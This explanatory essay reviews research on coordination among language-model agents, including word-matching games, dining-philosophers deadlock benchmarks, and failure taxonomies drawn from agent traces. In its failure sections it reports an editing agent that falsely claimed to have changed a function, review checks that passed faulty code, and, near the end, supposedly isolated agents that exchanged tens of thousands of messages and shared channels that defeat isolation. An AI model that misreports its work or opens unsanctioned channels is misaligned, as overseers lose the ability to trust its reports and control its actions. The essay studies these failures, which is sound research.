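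Psychologists often test reasoning about other minds with the Sally-Anne story, in which a child must predict that Sally will look for an object where she left it, even though Anne has since moved it. Language models do well on such stories, but they may have seen many similar ones in training. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play a game instead.

Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word, and they can't communicate. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose among "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, and their instructions tell them this.

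| Condition | Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | How often most models matched on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Both players | stitches | Less than half the time |
| Asymmetric | Only the tailor | scalpel | About 20 to 30% |
| Zero knowledge | Neither player | bicycle | 10 to 30% with a prompt to consider what the other player knows, almost never without it |

In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon cannot know that "fabric" or "stitches" means anything to the other player. The tailor should realise this and choose "scalpel". The surgeon knows that the other player knows it is a surgeon, so it should also choose "scalpel". When neither player knows the other's profession, "bicycle" stands out as the only word unrelated to the others.

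Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. In the third, even this model had difficulty unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16.

Rocca and colleagues also looked for 11 kinds of error in the reasoning the models wrote before choosing. In the asymmetric condition, the most common errors concerned the other player's knowledge. For example, one model playing a tailor wrote that the surgeon knew its profession, even though it had just read the opposite in its instructions. The models rarely made such errors about their own knowledge. When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common error was to choose a word linked to one's own profession, as if it would stand out to anyone. Players in the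 symmetric condition were more likely to make odd associations between words and professions, or to invent extra rules, such as requiring the choice to be original.

In many failed games, however, the players described each other's knowledge correctly and still chose different words. Asking the models to reason step by step tended to reduce lucky matches on words other than the expected one, but it increased matches on the expected word only for the most capable models.

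The study is a pilot with ten scenarios, so each model played only ten games per condition and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, including its own. Its high score may be partly because the word associations were its own. Rocca and colleagues have not yet measured how well its judgements agree with people's.

The paper describes the players' knowledge of each other as common knowledge, but the instructions don't establish this. In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon reads that the other player knows its profession, but not that the other player knows the surgeon lacks the same information. A careful surgeon might therefore worry that the other player expects it to look for a word they have in common, such as "stitches". The game tests whether models can use one or two levels of nested knowledge, and a model could play it perfectly well without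 common knowledge.

### Questions taken from failed jobs

A model that can report what its partner believes may still fail to use that information. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues) tested models as players in four cooperative games and on 198 multiple-choice questions about such games. In a summary of this and related work, *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) reports that models scored above 80 per cent on questions about the game but below 40 per cent on questions about what a partner knew. It also cites a study of simulated households in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored zero on the hardest tasks that required using them.

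Ishfaq and Melo wanted test questions that came from actual teamwork. They started from a public collection of records of agent teams at work, and took failures that annotators had labelled as misalignment between agents. A record had to meet four conditions:

- a teammate had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge
- another agent acted without taking this properly into account
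- the record contained enough evidence to identify a better action
- the case could become a question with a reasonably clear answer.

In one usable case, a coder wrote a time such as "09:30" into a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23. The tester then tested whether the job ran on schedule. The question is what the coder wrongly believed, and the correct answer also includes the point that the tester should have checked the format first.

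Of the 242 records that Ishfaq and Melo coded, only 39 met all four conditions. Another 21 were ambiguous, including several in which a programmer built a graphical interface although the task specified a command line. The programmer may have ignored the request, or may have followed a framework setting that specified a graphical interface. Another 36 records had no teammate with an identifiable role or belief, and the other 146 failed for other reasons. Ishfaq and Melo had already excluded 258 records from one framework, in which the agent's "partner" was a program that ran code.

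The low yield suggests that many failures labelled as misalignment have little to do with tracking what a teammate knows. But it doesn't measure how common tracking failures are, because a record also had to be clear enough to make a good question. The 53 records from teams running GPT-4o in one framework gave 28 usable questions, while the 86 from teams running the weaker CodeLlama gave none. Many of the CodeLlama teams got stuck in loops or repeated their prompts, so there was no isolated mistake to ask about.

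Two people independently classified a sample of 18 records and agreed on 17. Eight of the records were easy cases from the framework in which the partner only ran code, so their agreement on nine of the other ten is more informative.

Ishfaq and Melo then trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 questions and tested it on 28 new ones. It passed two, the same number as before training. The training steps were so small that the model barely changed. The scoring was also crude, since an answer passed if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, whether or not it was right about the teammate. Ishfaq and Melo present the work as a pilot that shows how to build such questions, and it provides no evidence about how well current models would answer them.

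### Five philosophers and five forks

Agents' expectations about each other matter in a different way in the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised for studying programs that share resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If each picks up the fork on the left and waits for the one on the right, nobody ever eats, a situation called deadlock.

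DPBench (2026) is a benchmark in which copies of one language model play the philosophers. At each step they all choose at the same moment whether to pick up a fork, release what they hold or wait. With five philosophers and no communication, 25 per cent of GPT-5.2's games ended in deadlock, compared with 55 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 70 for Grok 4.1, 77 for Llama 4 Maverick and 90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that chose at random got stuck in only 13 per cent of games. (The gap between them and GPT-5.2 may be chance, since each figure rests on 20 or 30 games.)

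Most of the further tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Games that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% |
| A message sent along with each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of discussion before each action | 0% |
| Five rounds of discussion before each action | 5% |
| A prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
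| A prompt to wait sometimes instead of grabbing a fork | 0% |
| A rule that settles which fork each philosopher takes first | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Three rounds of discussion also raised the number of meals per step from 0.15 to 0.56, so the philosophers did not avoid deadlock merely by doing nothing. The zero deadlock rate comes from 20 games, so the true rate could be as high as about 16 per cent.

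However, an early press account, gentic.news' *The Coordination Crisis* (2026), reported in February that communication did not prevent deadlock and could make it more frequent. It described a version of the paper with eight conditions, which varied the timing of the choices, the size of the group and whether the agents could communicate. The current version still finds no benefit from a single message, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate from 77 to 93 per cent. But this version also varies the number of discussion rounds, and several rounds eliminated deadlock for the one model tested.

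The explanation has also changed. gentic.news attributed the failure to models reasoning alike and therefore making the same choices. The current version puts more weight on the rules of the game, which require identical agents to commit before they receive anything that could make them choose differently.

The two kinds of communication differ in timing as well as in the number of rounds. According to the published prompts, an agent that sent a single message wrote it in the same reply as its choice of action, so its neighbours could read it only after making their own choices. In the longer discussions, the agents exchanged messages before acting. A test with one round of discussion before each action would show whether the agents need several rounds or only need to talk before they act.

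### Why a few rounds can be enough

No number of messages lets the two generals coordinate their attack, because any message might get lost. In DPBench, the software puts each message directly into the receiver's next prompt, and nothing in the design loses or delays messages. All the agents finish one round before the next begins, and their prompts state the current round number, the total number of rounds, and that agents act only after the last round. The proof that agents can't gain new common knowledge over unreliable links therefore doesn't apply.

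It is less clear how much common knowledge the discussion creates. The paper describes the channel as a broadcast, but the prompts show each philosopher only the messages from its two neighbours. At a table of five, everyone sits within two places of everyone else, so a plan can reach the whole table in two rounds if the neighbours choose to pass it on. The agents are also not told that delivery is certain, and a philosopher that announces a plan may not follow it.

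The task is also much easier than a coordinated attack, in which a general who attacks alone loses the battle. One philosopher can prevent this deadlock by holding back, and it needn't know that anyone has noticed. If four philosophers each hold their left fork and the fifth holds none, a neighbour can eat with the fork left on the table. The philosopher that holds back may lose a turn.

The same point applies to the prompts that prevented deadlock without discussion. The rule about which fork to take first works as long as every philosopher follows it, even if none of them considers the others. The prompt to predict the neighbours' choices looks more like a test of reasoning about other minds, but it also includes advice to wait if everyone is likely to grab a fork at once, so an agent could have succeeded by following that advice.

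Agents can still deadlock when they take turns instead of choosing simultaneously. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of newer models act one after another, in an order that changed each round, without communicating. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 per cent of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent.

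Although each philosopher could see only its own two forks, GPT-5.4 had enough information to avoid its deadlocks. The philosophers could have followed the rule of never picking up a first fork unless both were free. A deadlock requires each of the five philosophers to hold one of the five forks. Whoever picked up the last fork would have seen that its other fork was already taken, so the rule would have stopped it.

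Low deadlock rates can also be misleading. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 per cent of games, but none of its philosophers ate. In a separate test, a small DeepSeek model produced no actions that the software could read, yet received a nearly ideal reward because it had avoided deadlock. Evidence that agents have learned to coordinate therefore needs to include the number of meals as well as the deadlock rate.

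### Common knowledge, weaker substitutes or similarity

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani and colleagues ask whether language-model agents coordinate through common knowledge or through weaker substitutes. Fagin and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that coordinated action requires common knowledge when nobody can attain it in practice. Agents that coordinate over unreliable or badly timed channels, as many real teams do, must therefore rely on something weaker and accept some risk of failure. The question remains open where common knowledge is available, as it may be when agents share a prompt or talk in synchronised rounds.

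One candidate is common p-belief, which replaces certainty at every level with a sufficiently high probability. Some evidence suggests that people use it. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) reports that a model based on common p-belief accounted for people's decisions in a simple coordination task better than three alternatives. A similar analysis of language models would need a task in which the agents' confidence about each other varies, and neither the word game nor DPBench was designed for this.

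A rival explanation is that copies of one model tend to give the same answer to the same prompt, without knowing anything about each other. This looks like coordination in a game where the aim is to choose the same word, but it causes deadlock among the philosophers when they all reach for the fork on the same side. If each of five copies reaches for the left fork 95 per cent of the time, all five do so together 77 per cent of the time. If each tossed a coin, they would all reach for the same side only 6 per cent of the time. The low deadlock rate of the random players in DPBench fits this explanation.

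Rocca and colleagues' results show the limits of similarity. Their players were also copies, but they had different professions, which often led them to choose different words when neither knew the other's profession. Similarity alone also does not easily explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in the asymmetric condition, where the two copies had different instructions and both chose the surgeon's word. To do this, the tailor had to take account of what the surgeon knew.

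Even there, similarity may have helped. The tailor could have worked out what it would choose if it were a surgeon with those instructions, and a copy of the same model would probably make the same choice. This requires some knowledge of the partner's situation, but the prediction may be right only because the partner reasons the same way.

The logical definition of common knowledge cannot distinguish these explanations by itself. Suppose two copies of a model always give the same answer to the same prompt, and both receive that prompt in every possible state. Then they choose the same word in every state, so it is common knowledge that they will match, even if neither copy has any notion of a partner. If the set of possible states is widened to include other kinds of partner, this common knowledge disappears, though the copies behave exactly as before. Whether agents coordinate *through*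 common knowledge depends on what they base their choices on, which the indistinguishability graph doesn't describe.

Experiments with different partners could help show why Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its partner. If it did so only because they were copies, it should do much worse with an equally capable model from another company. If it worked from what the instructions said about the two players, changing the partner should matter less. Rocca and colleagues plan such tests. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that leading models failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple environments. This suggests that much of their success with copies may come from similarity, though models that are poor at reasoning about any partner would fail in the same way.

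## Failure records and developers' reports

Experiments show what can go wrong in a team of agents, but not how often failures occur when no experimenter has hidden a fact or broken a link. The main evidence on frequency comes from traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote, which tools they used and what the tools returned. Two research groups have sorted large numbers of traces by type of failure, and some developers have described what they changed after a failure.

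### Fourteen types of failure

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks whose agents worked on programming, maths and general assistant tasks. The agent teams' failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. Six experts read 150 of the traces and listed the types of failure they found. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces in batches of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each batch. By the final rounds their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

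OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. On traces that people had also labelled, it found 77 per cent of the failures they had found, and 83 per cent of its labels matched theirs.

| Type of failure | Category | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | System design | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | System design | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task's requirements | System design | 11.8% |
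| Losing the conversation history | System design | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the assigned role | System design | 1.5% |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | Misalignment between agents | 13.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | Misalignment between agents | 7.4% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Misalignment between agents | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | Misalignment between agents | 2.2% |
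| Ignoring another agent's input | Misalignment between agents | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | Misalignment between agents | 0.85% |
| Checking the result wrongly | Verification | 9.1% |
| Checking too little or not at all | Verification | 8.2% |
| Ending the job too early | Verification | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of all the labels, and a single trace can have several labels. Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32 per cent, but some types in this category need not involve poor communication. The largest, acting against one's own reasoning, concerns a single agent, and an agent can also drift away from its task on its own. The remaining four types in the category make up about 12 per cent of the labels.

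The choice of frameworks also affects the shares. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2 supply 1,357 of the traces. The first two simulate software companies, and in AG2 a student agent and an assistant solve maths problems. AppWorld supplies only 30 traces, although its agents depend more on each other's information. Cemri and colleagues built the AppWorld team by dividing up the work of a single agent. Each agent has the documentation for one service, such as email or music, and a supervisor holds the user's passwords, so no agent can do the job alone. The 0.85 per cent for withheld information is therefore a poor guide to teams whose members start with different facts.

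A label can also be common in failed runs without pointing to a common cause of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models and found repeated steps in 71 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, but also in 59 per cent of its successful ones. The difference was much larger for wrong checking, which appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Cemri and colleagues made a similar comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT and concluded that withheld information is especially damaging, because it occurred almost only in failed runs. But their percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 runs per framework, in which withheld information would have occurred once for each framework.

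### Debates in which agents read each other's answers

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied more uniform teams by running 7,300 debates on benchmark questions about subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. In most debates, three, five or seven agents first answered separately. They then read each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, Pitre and colleagues sorted the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round.

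GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each failed debate and proposed one or more labels with supporting evidence. The researchers and their software then grouped the labels into a list of types. Three people also labelled each of 200 debates. For the detailed types, the automatic labels matched those the three people agreed on with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no missing or extra labels.

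| Type of failure | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |
| Agreeing too early | 1,913 | 59.6% |
| Not finding the evidence, or matching it to the wrong thing | 715 | 22.3% |
| Ignoring a useful correction | 494 | 15.4% |
| Missing information or poor coordination because of roles or access | 393 | 12.2% |
| Ignoring or not sharing a tool result or other evidence | 300 | 9.3% |
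| Understanding the question differently | 98 | 3.1% |
| Sharing information poorly | 29 | 0.9% |

Poor sharing is rare here partly because the software gave every agent the question and showed it what the others had written. The agents' information differed mainly in runs where only some roles could read a supporting text or use a tool. The label for roles and access covers those runs, but it also covers poor coordination, so missing information of this kind may have affected fewer than 393 debates.

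These debates came close to the conditions for common knowledge, since all the agents read the same answers between synchronised rounds. An agent that ignored a correction did not do so because it was unsure whether the others had seen it. But agents can have common knowledge of the answers given without knowing which is right. In 13.5 per cent of the debates on six of the datasets, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer and the team still ended with a wrong one. A correct minority turned a wrong majority around in only 5.8 per cent. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7 and 2.5 per cent.

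Pitre and colleagues compared failure rates under different conditions. On two sets of questions that require facts from several passages, letting agents retrieve evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three to seven agents, giving agents explicit roles or adding a supervisor had no clear effect on the overall failure rate.

One of those sets, MuSiQue, also allows a rough comparison between levels of access to the evidence. A team of three answered correctly 18 per cent of the time with the question alone, 39 per cent when only agents in certain roles could read the supporting text, and 53 per cent when the agents shared access to it. With seven agents, the figures were 15, 51 and 53 per cent. The role-based runs also used different instructions, so access may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern fits Heng's finding that discussion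 cannot replace a missing observation, and suggests that a larger team can make up for much of the restricted access by talking.

The comparison with successful debates is weaker. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of 500 successful debates. A wrong framing persisted in 8 per cent of the successful debates and 60 per cent of the failed ones, while reasoning errors were equally common in both. However, the model that labelled the failed debates had access to the outcome, which probably made it search harder for a cause of failure, and the model that labelled the successful ones did not have access.

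### Where the information was

Neither list sorts failures by what each agent had observed, but the published examples allow a rough sorting. In some, an agent never received a fact it needed. In an AppWorld task, the agent for the phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login failed repeatedly, and the task failed. The two agents had distributed knowledge of how to log in and an open channel between them, so they didn't need a different wiring graph. Cemri and colleagues attribute such failures to agents' poor understanding of what their teammates need to know, which standard message formats would not improve.

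In other cases an agent had the fact and then lost it. An agent in HyperAgent, a framework for repairing software, discovered that the LightGBM library was not installed and replaced it in a test. Later it went back to LightGBM as if it had never learned this. Cemri and colleagues classify this as lost conversation history, which is the effect of a filter that shortens an agent's context. An agent with its full history might behave the same way if it overlooked the relevant line.

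Many failures had little to do with missing information. One agent had to work out how long a painter needed for the last seven of 12 rooms, at seven hours a room, and answered 14 hours. It then read another agent's solution, which gave the correct answer of 49. It confirmed that 49 was right but also claimed to have found an error in the calculation, and its final answer was still 14. Similarly, a faulty chess program passed ChatDev's review because the checks were superficial, such as whether the code compiled, and did not test the program against the rules of chess, which all the agents knew.

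Neither list has a label for teams in which every agent knows a fact but none knows that the others know it. Such a team might repeat finished work, wait for an unnecessary confirmation, or add code to satisfy a reviewer who would not have objected. An annotator would probably label the repeated work as repetition and might not notice the other two problems. The two studies therefore provide no estimate of how often teams fail because they lack nested or common knowledge.

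Even a withheld fact can be hard to recognise. HyperAgent's Navigator, which finds the relevant code, worked out a fix for one bug but sent the planner only the code. The annotators labelled this as withholding information. In another task the Navigator also found a fix and left it out of its report, but the annotators labelled this as acting against one's own reasoning. In both cases, the planner never observed the fix. Some of the labels for acting against one's own reasoning (13.2 per cent of the total) may therefore belong under withheld information (0.85 per cent).

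Annotators cannot classify other cases from a trace alone. In the first of these jobs, the agent that runs tests said that its output was only an example, but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the result as a pass. The remark may have stayed in the testing agent's own notes, a filter may have removed it, or the planner may have received it and ignored it. To tell which happened, an annotator needs the exact text that entered the planner's context at that step.

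That text still wouldn't be enough to identify a failure of nested knowledge, because an agent's context doesn't show what it concluded about its teammates. A researcher would have to ask the agent, or rerun the step with one line changed to state that the others have read the same message. Ishfaq and Melo had a related difficulty when they searched failure records for clear cases of an agent misjudging a teammate.

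Using a stronger model as annotator may not solve the problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that failed runs often finish without an error message. Language models that judged the cause of a failure could also disagree, even when given the same material and definitions.

### What developers changed

Changing a team and running it again gives better evidence about causes than a label does. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, whose original team solved 25 per cent of 32 programming tasks. New prompts, which let only senior roles end a conversation and told the testers to look for unusual cases, raised this to 34.4 per cent. Another version solved 40.6 per cent. It replaced the one-way flow of work with a loop, so that the program went back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews.

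The number of programs rose from eight to 11 and 13. The loop let the programmer learn what the reviewers had found, but it also gave the team more attempts and a stricter rule for stopping, so the return channel may not account for all five extra programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of small coding problems, the loop raised the score only from 89.6 to 91.5 per cent.

The same researchers replaced AG2's student and assistant with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 84.25 to 88.83 per cent, but the original pair reached 89 per cent with a better prompt. With GPT-4, the new agents made no significant difference to accuracy. A change of topology that helps one model may not help another, and adding a few sentences to the prompt may work just as well.

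Comparing whole frameworks leaves the same doubt. On 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT, a pipeline, had 60 to 68 per cent fewer design and alignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. ChatDev's separate review and testing phases may explain its better checking, but the two frameworks also differ in their prompts and working procedures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers cannot use Cemri and colleagues' list to predict a system's likely failures from its architecture alone.

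Companies that run agent teams for customers see more ordinary use than researchers do. Anthropic wrote fuller task descriptions for its research subagents, which changed the information each one started with but added no channel between them. A subagent has less need to see what the others are doing if their assignments don't overlap. Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin, warned in June 2025 that agents working in parallel make conflicting assumptions. The two coders who choose different names for the currency field have this problem, and fuller instructions help only if whoever writes them foresees the choice.

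Teams of agents have been more popular for research than for programming, perhaps because questions for a web search can often be answered separately, whereas one part of a program depends on many small decisions made in the others. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research system was in use by 2025, while experience with coding agents had shown that teams were the wrong tool for focused programming. Developers' reports are useful for the problems they describe, but a company that sells agents has an interest in presenting its own design as the solution.

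### Declared and actual wiring

A framework's diagram usually shows which agents send each other messages. In HyperAgent, a planner sends tasks to the agents that navigate, edit and run the code, and they report back to it. During a bug repair in the web framework Flask, the editing agent reported changing a function that it had not changed. No message contained this information, but the agent that runs the code discovered it when a test failed, because both agents had access to the same files.

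The actual wiring graph therefore has an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can change something the second can read, such as a file, a database, a web page, or a tool with a memory. In the Flask case the extra arrow exposed a false report. In other cases such an arrow defeats the purpose of the design. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context, so that the coder's reasoning won't influence it, may still find that reasoning in the notes saved with each code change. Agents that are meant to vote independently may find each other's answers in a shared folder, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is right.

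Agents can also find channels that nobody intended them to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages during an evaluation in July.

An overlooked channel matters most for conclusions about what agents cannot know. If the planner tells the coder p over an intact channel, the coder learns p whether or not other routes exist. But if the developer or the coder agent concludes from the diagram that the reviewer cannot have heard of p, that conclusion may be wrong. To verify that agents are isolated, the developer has to compare what each agent can read with what every other agent can write, and block any overlap in the software. Instructing agents not to look is a weaker safeguard, since agents in the traces often disobey instructions.

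Agents that share files may overwrite each other's changes, but the failure records cover very little of this. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a detector for clashes over shared data. The detector found none in 600 of Cemri and colleagues' traces. According to the paper, this is because those traces record conversations and tool use, while such clashes occur in data that several agents read and change. The result therefore doesn't show that clashes are rare in teams that share a repository.

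Pitre and colleagues likewise exclude software development and teams that work mainly through files or a shared board. Other studies do little to fill the gap. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brings together 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents, but only two are mainly about coordination between agents.
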